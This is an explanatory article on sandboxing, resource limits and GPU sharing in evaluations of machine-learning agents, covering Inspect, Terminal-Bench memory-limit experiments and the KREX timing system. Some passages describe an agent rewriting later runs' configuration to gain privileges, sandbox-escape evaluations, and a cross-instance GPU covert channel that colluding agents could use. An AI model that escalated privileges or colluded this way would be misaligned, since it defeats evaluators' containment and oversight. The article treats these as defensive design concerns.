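# Sandbox and Resource Isolation in Evaluations of Machine-Learning Agents

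## What a sandbox isolates and what agent runs share

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model does a task by issuing commands, writing files and running programs, instead of answering a question in text. For machine-learning agents, the task is itself machine-learning work, such as training a classifier, rebuilding a published model or speeding up GPU code. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, from set-up to grading. A benchmark can need hundreds of runs and GPUs are expensive, so many runs usually share a cluster, and often a single machine, at the same time.

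The model writes the code in a run, and nobody reviews it beforehand, so evaluators execute it in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the code can reach and how much of the machine it can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, maintains an open-source evaluation framework named Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that agents are a harder case than ordinary untrusted software because it is difficult to predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue misaligned goals. AISI's main concern there is accidental damage to infrastructure, though it also runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape.

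The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on its provider's servers. The *harness* is the software that passes the model's tool calls to the environment, enforces limits and records the run. Inspect keeps the harness outside too and sends commands into the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for this part of Inspect, only work that a tool requests through the sandbox interface runs in the sandbox. The tool's own code runs in the harness process, so an agent with a web-search tool can still have internet access when its sandbox has no network.

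### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Every program depends on the operating system's *kernel*, which controls the hardware and handles requests (*system calls*) for files, memory and network connections. A *container*, the most common kind of sandbox, is a group of ordinary processes on the host machine. The host's kernel limits what these processes can access and how much of the machine's resources they can use. All containers on the machine share that kernel.

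The kernel has separate features for controlling what is visible to a process and what resources it can use. *Namespaces* control visibility by making processes inside them appear to have their own copy of something that is really global. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process numbers, mounted file systems, network devices and user identities. *Control groups*, or cgroups, limit resource use. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes a processor limit set as a quota of time per period, so a group with 200,000 microseconds in every 100,000 gets the equivalent of two cores. If a group reaches its memory limit and the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group.

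A third feature filters system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the most important security boundary a container has, but it reduces compatibility. A trivial Linux program needs 15 distinct system calls, while the paper cites a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation, so a filter strict enough to provide confidence in its security tends to break software that people need.

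gVisor, an open-source sandbox, avoids this dilemma by putting a second kernel in between. It is a program, written in the language Go, that reimplements the Linux system-call interface and runs as a normal user process (hence "user-space kernel"). When a sandboxed program asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host kernel never receives the call. Some requests do require help from the host, but gVisor makes its own limited calls for these and never forwards the original. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. On the other hand, any Linux feature that gVisor has not reimplemented is simply missing for the agent.

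A virtual machine gives the workload its own kernel on virtual hardware, and the processor helps enforce the separation. A *microVM* is a small, fast virtual machine. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built for its own cloud products, adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM and boots to application code in under 125 milliseconds. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose software it replaces. Its developers kept it small partly by removing device drivers, including the one for GPUs, which is a problem for runs that have to train a model.

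Sandbox boundaries make it harder for a workload to escape, but they do much less to manage competition between busy workloads for the same processor. Firecracker leaves that competition to the host's ordinary Linux scheduler and memory manager, and gVisor lets the workload use the processor freely within its cgroup limits. An evaluator who moves from containers to microVMs therefore gets a stronger boundary but may not get steadier timings.

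### One run, from queue to grade

*ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build biological AI tools, is a good example. It ran on Inspect and on a Kubernetes cluster rented from Amazon Web Services. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines. It groups the containers into *pods* and places each pod on a machine, called a *node*.

When the harness requests a pod, the cluster scheduler has to find a machine for it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the default scheduler filters out machines that cannot meet the pod's resource requests, scores the rest and picks the highest, choosing at random among ties. If no machine fits, the pod waits. Runs therefore share a queue, and a busy cluster shortens the agent's working time if the evaluator starts the clock at the request instead of at the first command. The resource filter also uses the amounts the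 pod requested, which may be quite different from what the training job uses, so two heavy jobs with modest requests can be placed on the same machine.

The chosen machine fetches a container image, a packaged file system with the libraries and task files. The run shares a registry (the server that stores images), a network link, a disk and a cache of earlier images with other runs. The image can also change unintentionally between runs, because a tag such as "python:3.12-bookworm" may point to a different image after the publisher's next update. AISI's manual advises pinning the exact image by its digest, a fingerprint of the contents. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring deployment environments, pins image versions and re-verifies its reference solutions before evaluation to catch drift in the registry.

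Each *ReproBAIT* pod had one NVIDIA A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory, and independent attempts ran concurrently. Other evaluators let several agents share one GPU, either in turns or at the same time. The cgroup memory limit does not help them divide the GPU's memory, because it counts only host memory used by programs, cached files, kernel structures and network buffers. An agent with sole use of a GPU still shares processor cores, host memory, disk and network with other runs on the same machine.

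**Commands.** Once the agent starts work, the harness sends the task to the model's API, receives a command, runs it in the sandbox, sends back the output, and repeats. The API also serves many other runs, and a slow reply uses up part of a time limit just as slow training does. The harness has queues too. By default, Inspect allows two sandboxes per processor at a time in Docker, the most widely used container software, and one subprocess per processor. AISI warns that pushing container software past its limits leads to instability and failed evaluations.

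Traffic that leaves the sandbox, such as an agent's request to download a package, is called *egress*, and egress rules determine which of it gets through. An *allowlist* names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. *ReproBAIT* gave its agents an allowlist for package installation and its scorer pods no network access. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), where agents train baseline models from supplied data, the container could reach only the language-model provider's API. An agent program that runs inside the container needs at least that access to call its own model.

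By default, a pod in a Kubernetes cluster can open any outbound connection, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies* for version 1.36. A policy can restrict these connections only if the cluster's network plugin enforces policies, so an evaluator can submit a deny-all rule and still have an open network. An enforced deny-all rule also blocks DNS, the service that turns names into addresses, and package installation may then fail in a way that looks like the agent's mistake. No policy can block traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on. This matters because, as gVisor's *Security Model* points out, an attacker doesn't need to gain privileges inside a container if the host runs an exploitable service that the container can reach over the network.

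Inspect's Docker default is stricter because the configuration it generates turns off the container's network. However, a custom configuration replaces the generated one. If a user writes a configuration file only to set a memory limit, the container gets Docker's default outbound internet access unless the file also turns the network off.

The training process reads data from disk, prepares it on processor cores and computes on the GPU, and another workload on the same machine can slow it at any of these points. Resource caps only partly prevent interference. The caps on one machine may add up to more than the machine has. For example, ten containers capped at 16 GB each will start on a 128 GB machine, but they will run out of memory if all of them use their full share. Reserving 16 GB for each container in advance prevents this. Processor caps divide up time, and Heo notes that the accounting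 ignores the processor's frequency, so two runs with equal processor time may have done different amounts of work. If two runs read the same dataset file, the cached copy counts against the memory of only one of them, and which one is unpredictable.

**Grading.** Finally, a grader scores what the agent built. *ReproBAIT* kept the held-out test data and scoring logic in a separate pod. It terminated the agent and all its background processes before scoring began, so that a leftover training process could not keep improving the model after the agent's time was up. The submitted tool had to run to produce predictions, so it ran under an account with no access to the answers. The scorer then killed anything left running, computed the metric, and compared fingerprints of the submitted files from before and after to reject late changes.

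Benchmarks differ in whether the agent is still running when its work is evaluated. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), whose agents build AI agents of their own, halts the agent's container before the evaluation environment starts. *EdgeBench* (2026) cannot do this, because its runs last a day or more and the agent gets feedback along the way. It queues each submission, copies the code into a temporary judge container with the hidden tests, returns only the feedback the task allows, and destroys the container, while the agent may keep working. This design seems reasonable for long runs, but it relies more on the isolation between the two containers, because the hidden tests are in use during the agent's run.

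Graders also run on shared hardware and services. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI infrastructure code, grades patches on real GPUs and counts harness faults separately, so that it never records an infrastructure error as a model failure. In *FDE-Bench*, schedulers, image caches and network timing all affect the checks. Its grader therefore checks for stability over a period of time, such as an unchanged restart count, rather than at a single instant. Its server sweep put at most two grading episodes on a cluster.

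### Containment, interference and leakage

The precautions in that walk have three different aims, which are easy to run together under the one word "isolation".

*Containment* means that a run cannot reach or affect anything outside its intended scope. *Interference* is a change in a run's result caused by other workloads on shared hardware or services. *Leakage* occurs when the agent receives information that the evaluators meant to withhold, including information from other runs. Agache and colleagues similarly distinguish two concerns in cloud computing: security, where one customer's workload must not access or infer another's data, and the "noisy neighbor" effect, where one workload slows others down. Evaluations need leakage as a separate category because some information must be withheld from the agent even when there is only one customer.

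Suppose an agent has to speed up a GPU routine and is scored on the measured running time. The original takes 10 milliseconds, and the agent's version takes 8 on an idle card. If another job starts on the same card while the harness is timing the agent's version, the measurement might come out at 11 milliseconds, and a 20% saving would be recorded as a 10% slowdown. This can happen even if the container is perfectly sealed and the agent can neither get out nor reach the answers.

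Conversely, if the same agent has a whole machine to itself and open internet access, no neighbour will disturb its timings, but it can send traffic anywhere and look up a published solution. Two agents can also run in sealed containers, each with its own GPU, but share a directory of past transcripts. Nothing leaves the machine and neither run is slowed, yet the second agent can copy the first one's work. *GDPevo* (2026), which studies whether agents improve from experience on business tasks, guards against this by mounting only allowlisted files in each container, so that parallel attempts cannot read each other's work, the source answers, the evaluator's files or earlier traces.

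What counts as leakage depends on what the test withholds. *AppSci-Bench* normally keeps every record that an evaluation case touches out of the environment where the agent builds. The exception is its customer-relations task, which withholds the questions but uses the same data for building and evaluation, on the grounds that every answer is a total computed over ordinary records.

One weakness can also compromise both containment and the validity of later results. AISI describes an agent that uses write access to a single host directory to rewrite the configuration file for later runs, giving them more privileges than the evaluator intended, or to redirect a later run's shared directory, exposing other host files. The first run has then broken containment, and a later run may find answers it was not supposed to see. Inspect blocks writable host directories by default for this reason.

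Progress on one aim is little evidence of progress on the others. AISI's sandboxing protocol grades isolation along three axes: *tooling* (which tools the model may use and whether it may execute code), *host* (whether it can escape to or compromise the machine) and *network* (which outside systems it can contact). All three mainly concern containment, so an evaluation could use the strictest setting on every axis and still mismeasure the speed of a GPU routine. Strict isolation can also affect scores. An agent that cannot install a library it would normally use may score lower, and that score measures its performance under the restriction.

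Whether a sandbox is good enough depends on the claim being made about the agent and the risk being guarded against. An evaluator might claim that an agent trained an accurate model without seeing the test answers, that its code runs 20% faster, or that it would leave outside systems alone if it could reach them. The same set-up can support one of these claims and be useless for another.

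## Memory and CPU limits in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 experiment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began to study resource limits because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent works through on a command line, and Anthropic was running it on a rented Kubernetes cluster. Pod errors were ending up to 6% of the tasks, mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with the model's skill. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the way the cluster enforced the benchmark's resource limits.

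Each Terminal-Bench task has a written instruction, a container image, a reference solution, tests that run once the agent stops, and budgets for processor cores, memory and time. Some tasks are machine-learning jobs, such as train-fasttext and caffe-cifar-10. Task authors set the budgets from their own resource use (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026), and some budgets were too tight. Official submissions must run every task five times and may not override the limits, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The rule does not specify what happens when a container exceeds them.

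### Why a brief spike ends a run

Container software accepts both a *guaranteed allocation*, the memory it reserves for a container in advance, and a *hard limit*, at which the kernel starts killing the container's processes. Anthropic's cluster used the benchmark's figure for both.

Suppose a container has a hard memory limit of 4 GB. The agent's processes hold 3.5 GB, and a package installer needs another 1 GB for two seconds. Although the excess would be brief, the kernel enforces the limit at the moment of the request, and the run ends. With a guarantee of 4 GB and a hard limit of 12 GB, the same run would continue. Processor limits are less disruptive, because a container that uses up its quota only waits for the next period.

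Spikes like this are normal for coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded memory use every second during 144 runs on software-engineering tasks, with no memory limits. The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so, but test suites and package installations temporarily raised total use to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked for a few seconds at 4,060 MB, more than 15 times the average. A hard limit near the average would have killed that run, while reserving enough memory for the peak would have left over 90% of the reserved memory idle on average.

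The peaks are also hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got three entirely different solutions, which took between 222 and 402 seconds. A task author who measures one solution therefore learns little about what an agent will need.

The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation without killing them. The two set-ups had the same stated specification but gave different scores.

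### Six settings

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the whole benchmark under six resource settings. The strictest (1x) used the resources in each task's specification as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, and the loosest had no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% of runs at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no cap. The drop from 1x to 3x was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The success rate did not change significantly between 1x and 3x (p = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 40% of the time). It rose at limits above 3x, and with no cap it was 6 percentage points higher than at 1x (p < 0.01).

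Looser limits rescue runs that the kernel would have killed, and some of those runs succeed, but simple arithmetic rules this out as the full explanation. If each run ends in a success, an infrastructure error or an ordinary failure, the three shares add up to 100%, so the change in ordinary failures can be calculated from the changes in the other two.

| Change of setting | Infrastructure errors | Successes | Ordinary failures (implied) |
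|---|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | −3.7 points | about +2, within noise | about +1.7 |
| 3x to no cap | −1.6 points | almost +4 | about −2.4 |
| 1x to no cap | −5.3 points | +6 | about −0.7 |

Raising the limit beyond 3x removed errors from only 1.6% of runs. Even if all of those runs had then succeeded, they would leave more than 2 points of the gain above 3x unexplained, and those points can only come from runs that previously ended as ordinary failures. Testing only the two extremes could easily have hidden this, because the 5.3 points of avoided errors nearly account for the 6-point gain between them.

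The interpretation is less certain below 3x. Anthropic concluded that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while exploring and was never on track to a correct solution. The flat score fits that explanation. But the point estimates would also fit if about half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, and a p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the effect is zero. Anthropic also reports no separate significance test for the step from 3x to no cap, the comparison the argument depends on.

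The 0.5% of errors that remained without a cap must have had other causes, such as start-up failures on the cluster.

### How a limit favours one strategy

Anthropic attributes the extra successes above 3x to approaches that only work with plenty of memory because they use large dependencies, resource-intensive subprocesses or heavy test suites. The tasks that improved markedly included rstan-to-pystan and compile-compcert.

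The clearest example is bn-fit-modify, a task that requires fitting a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how variables depend on one another). Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

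Tight limits reward agents that use few resources, while loose limits reward agents that make good use of a large machine. Anthropic considers both legitimate things to test, which seems right, but a single score doesn't show which was tested unless the evaluator reports the limits. This problem is common in evaluations of machine-learning agents, because most machine-learning work involves installing large libraries and loading data into memory.

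A limit may also change a run without causing a recorded error. Zheng and colleagues describe a cgroup setting that determines whether the kernel kills every process in the group or only some of them. If it kills only some, the agent may see that a command died and try an approach that uses less memory, and the harness would record an ordinary run. This could account for part of the drop in ordinary failures above 3x, though Anthropic doesn't break those failures down.

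Anthropic repeated the main experiment with other Claude models, and the effect went in the same direction each time but varied in size. The trend also seemed to hold for other companies' models, but Anthropic did not test them rigorously.

Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. It varied only memory, up to 5 times the baseline, on 227 problems with 10 attempts each. Scores rose with each increase, but the total gain was only 1.54 points. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. This experiment isolates the effect of memory, whereas the Terminal-Bench experiment applied a single multiplier to the resource specification and cannot separate memory from processor time. Because the total gain on SWE-bench is so small, the steady rise is better evidence of an effect than the size of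 the gain.

### Setting the floor and the ceiling

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of 3x kept scores within noise and removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Other benchmarks will need different multipliers, so Anthropic asks evaluators to publish theirs.

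If the evaluator makes only a few runs, almost any ceiling passes the test, because even a large difference in scores can be "within noise". It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable, say 1 point, and then make enough runs to rule out anything larger.

Giving each container more memory can also leave less for the others on the same machine. A machine with 128 GB can hold 32 containers with a 4 GB guarantee, but only ten if the guarantee is 12 GB. Keeping the guarantee at 4 GB and raising only the ceiling to 12 GB still allows 32 containers, but their ceilings then add up to three times the machine's memory. The spikes that Zheng and colleagues measured last only a second or two, so large numbers of them will rarely coincide. Training jobs that hold their memory for an hour are more likely to overlap, so an evaluator who runs many of them on one machine could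 prevent spurious kills in one run but cause them in another by raising the ceiling.

Buchanan and colleagues, who repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1, object to calibrating limits on a particular set of agents. They prefer to derive limits from the task. Where a budget was too tight, they raised it to a "feasibility floor" of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests had been observed to need. An outsider can check this rule, and it doesn't shift when a new model behaves differently. Calibrating on agents can give different limits for different models, because the point at which extra memory starts to raise scores depends on what the tested agents try to do with it.

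But a floor based on the reference solution reflects only that solution's strategy. If the reference for a task like bn-fit-modify used little memory, a limit of 1.5 times that amount could still kill every agent that installs pandas. The maintainers seem to have recognized this problem. In the release notes for version 2.1, the Terminal-Bench (2026) team counted eight tasks whose budgets were too small for at least one valid approach, including approaches taken from frontier models' solutions. Resource limits were a minor part of that revision, which changed 28 tasks. Most of the change in pass rates came from five tasks where the tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

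For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method for setting time, processor and memory budgets, and Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic post, ran the calibration. However, the team applied the method differently, running the tasks with a large amount of headroom and choosing a setting that did not affect the final scores. Scores at that setting therefore match those under generous limits, whereas scores at the 3x ceiling on version 2.0 matched those under strict limits. The 3x ceiling would have failed the newer standard, since scores were almost 4 points higher without a cap. Version 4.0 measures what agents can do when resource limits rarely stop them, and it gives up most of the pressure towards efficiency that Anthropic wanted to keep. The team also treats any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so evaluators must rerun everything after such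 a change.

### Tests by others

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at AWS AI Labs (2026) came closest to an outside replication. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, they ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times each, with and without the benchmark's limits. They report that removing the limits typically raised scores by 5 to 10 points, but individual results varied more widely: Claude Sonnet 4.0 went from 41.8% to 42.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 73.9% to 83.1%, and GPT-5.2 from 62.7% to 74.6%.

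This supports the claim that limits affect scores and extends it to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. But it provides little evidence about memory, because Gupta and colleagues lifted the memory and time limits together, and most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that had kept running out of time, including train-fasttext and caffe-cifar-10. Buchanan and colleagues likewise found that over half of failed runs on version 2.1 ended in a timeout. When they gave agents up to 32 times as long, a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 mostly closed. Time limits may well matter more than memory limits on this benchmark, and Anthropic's experiment held time limits constant.

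The models' ranking also changed because removing the limits raised some scores more than others. GPT-5.2 scored below Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with limits, but above all three without them. A leaderboard shows only one of these rankings. Most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty of about 4 points either side of each score, and Gupta and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank providers.

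### How far to trust a small lead

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations, because moderate changes in resources moved its Terminal-Bench scores by just under 2 points and ordinary sampling error adds another 1 to 2. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb from one company's internal tests on one benchmark. It is also too low for extreme differences in resources, since going from 1x to no cap raised scores by 6 points.

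Published settings do differ that much. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6 with a guarantee of 1x and a ceiling of 3x. For the Laguna coding models, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) used 32 processors and 48 GB of memory in every Terminal-Bench 2.0 sandbox. A stated limit may also not be enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, recorded a limit of 8 GB for each container, but its sandbox allowed measured memory use to exceed it. Evaluators also differ on whether to score killed runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) keeps runs in which the agent itself exhausted the memory and drops those that the infrastructure cancelled.

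Some of the variation in pass rates comes from outside the container. Anthropic observed anecdotally that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect. This explanation is plausible when time limits constrain the agent, because Gupta and colleagues saw in their logs that slow replies and retries used up time the agent needed for the task. They also found that running several tasks on one machine split its network bandwidth and slowed the downloads that nearly every task requires.

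*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) guarded against both problems by running Terminal-Bench on a faster API tier, with at most four agents per server and no other experiments alongside them. It did not measure how the faster tier affected scores, so the size of the time-of-day effect remains unknown. Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several times of day and several days to average out the effect. An eight-hour time limit, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0, should also reduce it, because slow API responses would then rarely keep a run from finishing.

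## Sharing GPUs between agents in KREX and Metal Sandbox

An agent that optimizes GPU code spends most of its time reasoning, editing and compiling, and uses the GPU only in short bursts. Giving each agent its own GPU therefore leaves expensive hardware idle. Sharing a GPU between several agents reduces the idle time, but one agent's work can slow another's code while the harness is timing it. Control groups don't divide the GPU, so evaluators depend on the GPU maker's sharing mechanisms or on their own scheduler.

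### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

NVIDIA's simplest mechanism, *time-slicing*, makes programs take turns on the whole GPU. On a Kubernetes cluster, the administrator can declare that one GPU counts as four, which lets the scheduler assign it to four pods. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, every process gets an equal share of GPU time, whichever pod it belongs to. An agent that starts three GPU processes therefore gets about three times as much GPU time as an agent that starts one, while a pod that requests two shares gets no extra time. Time-slicing also doesn't isolate memory or faults between pods, so an agent that fills the GPU's memory can crash another agent's training job. The crash may be hard to trace because NVIDIA's monitoring tool can't attribute GPU metrics to individual containers under time-slicing.

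The *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) runs work from several processes on a GPU at the same time. Each process has its own GPU address space, which protects its data from the others. The administrator can cap how much GPU memory each process may allocate and how many *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs), the GPU's computing units, it may use. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* notes that the SM cap doesn't reserve particular SMs for a process, so work from two capped processes can still run on the same SM. A newer option assigns each process a fixed set of SMs. The processes still compete for memory bandwidth and cache, which NVIDIA lists as shared under MPS.

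A serious weakness of MPS is that a fatal GPU fault in one process affects every process on that GPU. NVIDIA's software reports the fault to all of them without identifying which one caused it, and all of them have to exit before the GPU accepts new work. The fault can also spread to a second GPU if one process uses both. One agent's bug could therefore end several runs at once. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that this weakness has limited the use of MPS in shared clusters, and they have designed a version that keeps the most common faults, which involve memory, from affecting other processes.

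NVIDIA warns that killing an MPS process with an ordinary signal while it has GPU work outstanding can also make other processes hang, fail or produce corrupted results. Harnesses routinely kill commands that exceed a time limit, so one agent's timeout could damage another agent's run. NVIDIA provides a command that safely ends a process's GPU work, and a harness using MPS should call it before killing a process. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* recommended MPS only for cooperating processes that act as a single application, which excludes unrelated agents.

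*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides the hardware. An A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory has eight memory slices and seven SM slices, and the smallest instance gets one of each. Each instance has its own share of the cache and its own path to memory. NVIDIA claims that this gives a workload predictable speed even when workloads in other instances are saturating their own memory connections, and that faults stay within an instance. The administrator can subdivide an instance, but the subdivisions share its memory. The GPU must be idle when the layout is changed.

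A hostile program can still learn something about programs in other MIG instances. *PAGE404* (2026) describes attacks on Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA chip that joins a processor and a GPU. Programs in separate instances communicated at up to about 8,500 bits per second by influencing how the chip moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. One of the methods also identified which language model another instance was running and estimated the length of its prompt. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites a separate flaw, in which MIG did not properly partition a cache of memory addresses.

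At 8,500 bits (about one kilobyte) per second, two agents could exchange a short program within seconds. Both would have to run code written for that purpose, so agents are unlikely to leak answers this way by accident. The risk is greater if the evaluation tests whether agents collude, or if outsiders use the same GPU.

### Why none of them suits the timing of code

Benchmarks of GPU coding agents typically score a *GPU routine*, a function that runs on the GPU, by how long it takes to run. (Programmers call such a function a kernel, but it is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) The agent also relies on these timings while it works, because it writes several versions and keeps the fastest.

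Under time-slicing, a routine may have to wait for other programs while the timer is running. Under MPS it keeps running, but it competes with other programs for SMs, cache and memory bandwidth. *Contention-Aware Flexible Execution for Machine Learning Workloads* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2026) measured the slowdown from this kind of competition. In one training job on AMD's MI300X GPUs, four major routines ran 19% to 68% slower when they overlapped with data transfers between GPUs. The competing work came from the same job, not another agent, but it used the same kinds of shared resources.

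MIG largely avoids this competition, but an instance has fewer SMs, less cache and less memory bandwidth than the full GPU. The version of the code that performs best on an instance may therefore not perform best on the full GPU.

Suppose a GPU has eight cores, and each core handles one block of work at a time. Version A splits its work into eight blocks of 10 microseconds each, and version B uses a different method with four blocks of 12 microseconds each. On the full GPU, each version finishes in one round, so A takes 10 microseconds and B takes 12. On an instance with four cores, A needs two rounds and takes 20 microseconds, while B still takes 12. An agent that tunes its code on the instance will keep B, the slower version on the full GPU, even if its measurements don't vary between runs.

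Kurzynski and colleagues observed this effect when they hid some of the GPU's cores from more than 80 matrix-multiplication routines. Routines that needed no extra rounds did not slow down, while some that needed twice as many slowed steeply. MIG is still a reasonable choice if the evaluator wants to know how fast code runs on an instance of a given size and uses that size for every run, but the result doesn't transfer to the whole GPU.

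None of the three mechanisms protects the host program that sends work to the GPU, so another agent's compilation can still delay that program.

### Reserving a GPU by session, command or region

The usual way to get trustworthy timings is an *exclusive reservation*, which gives one run sole use of a GPU for some period. *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible periods and describes a system built around the shortest. At Alibaba, one of the team's institutions, users submit over 300,000 jobs a day to time GPU routines. At peak hours the queued jobs need 4.8 times the available GPU capacity, yet the allocated GPUs are idle most of the time.

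When a GPU is allocated for a whole session, the agent keeps it from start to finish. In one session that Feng and colleagues profiled, commands that used the GPU took up 19.3% of the total time, and the GPU was active for only 17.4% of that. It was therefore active for about 3.4% of the session, or two minutes per hour. This is only one session, but in *Metal Sandbox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar share on a Mac with a different agent task. The GPU was active for 44 seconds in 31.6 minutes, or 2.3%.

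**Command.** The agent holds the GPU only while one benchmarking command runs, so other agents can use it between commands. Public leaderboards commonly work this way. This approach is less wasteful, but most of a command doesn't need exclusive use. Feng and colleagues found that in a typical 2.6-second command, start-up and compilation took 81% of the time, checking the routine's output took 10%, and the timed part took 8.5% (0.22 seconds). The output check uses the GPU, but another agent's work can only delay it, not change its result. When eight agents competed for one GPU, their commands held it for 82% of a nine-second window but timed code for only 7% of it.

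In KREX, an agent has exclusive use of the GPU only during a marked region of a command, usually the timed loop, and shares it the rest of the time.

An agent with a GPU to itself may still have to wait for agents on other GPUs in the same machine. A command that uses an NVIDIA GPU normally begins by creating a *context*, which holds the program's memory and state on the device. This requires a lock that covers every GPU on the machine, so the driver creates contexts one at a time. Creating 64 of them on one server took more than 30 seconds, even with the requests spread across different GPUs.

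### What unprotected sharing does to measurements

To measure the harm from sharing, Feng and colleagues replayed the same benchmarking commands alone and with eight per GPU. Without protection, the reported times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when the commands ran alone. Repeating a measurement under the same load doesn't correct this, because averaging removes random scatter but not a consistent slowdown. Dividing by a fixed factor doesn't work either, because the slowdown depends on what else is running on the GPU at the time.

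Sharing GPUs changed the measured times of some versions of a routine more than others, which matters because an agent mainly needs to know which version is faster. In one session, an agent had written several versions of a routine for mixture-of-experts language models. On an idle GPU, the fastest took 49.0 microseconds and the second fastest took 50.3. With 64 agents sharing GPUs, the same two versions measured 53.9 and 49.3 microseconds, so the agent would have kept the one that was slower on an idle GPU. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings among these versions, while a second run without sharing reproduced the original order.

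This was an unusually bad case. Feng and colleagues also compared rankings over whole sessions, using *Kendall's coefficient*. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, so it ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Six reversals in ten pairs give −0.2, but the median session under unprotected sharing scored 0.43, or about 28% of pairs reversed. When they repeated the measurements with one command per GPU, the median was 0.82, or about 9% reversed. Sharing therefore roughly tripled the number of wrong comparisons in a typical session.

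The versions in the example also differed by only 2.6%, and timings this short are noisy even on a GPU that isn't shared. When routines under 0.1 milliseconds were run twice on NVIDIA's H20 without sharing, the second time was at least 12.1% longer than the first in the worst 5% of cases. Since 2.6% is well within that variation, one repeat that gives the same order is only modest evidence that the order is correct.

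### How a marked region starts and ends

KREX lets agents run commands side by side until one of them reaches a region marked for exclusive use. The mark is a single line of code around the timed section. KREX then clears the GPU in a fixed order:

1. The agent's process takes a lock for that GPU, which only one agent can hold at a time.
2. KREX closes a gate to new GPU work from the other agents. Their processes can still run on the host, but any attempt to use the GPU waits.
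3. KREX drains the work that the other agents have already submitted. On NVIDIA GPUs, each process counts the calls it is still passing to the driver. A count of zero isn't enough, because the GPU may have work in its queue after the call has returned, so KREX also waits for the GPU to finish that work.
4. KREX freezes the other agents' processes on the host, including any child processes, so that they can't compete for processor time. It has to drain the GPU work before this step because a frozen process couldn't complete its outstanding calls.
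5. KREX flushes the GPU's cache, which may still hold the neighbours' data, and ties the threads that submit work for the timed code to reserved processor cores.
6. The timed code runs.

A process adds to its count before it checks the gate, so a call made just as the gate closes is either blocked or counted and drained. Each entry has its own number, which the other processes include when they confirm that they have finished, so KREX doesn't accept an old confirmation as a new one. If any part of the preparation fails, the request fails and KREX takes no measurement.

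When the timed code finishes, KREX unfreezes the other processes before it reopens the gate and releases the lock. If it released the lock first, another agent could enter its own timed region and freeze the same processes, and the late unfreezing would resume them during the new measurement.

Agents on other GPUs in the same machine keep running throughout, but they can't use the reserved cores because KREX assigns each GPU its own fixed set of processor cores.

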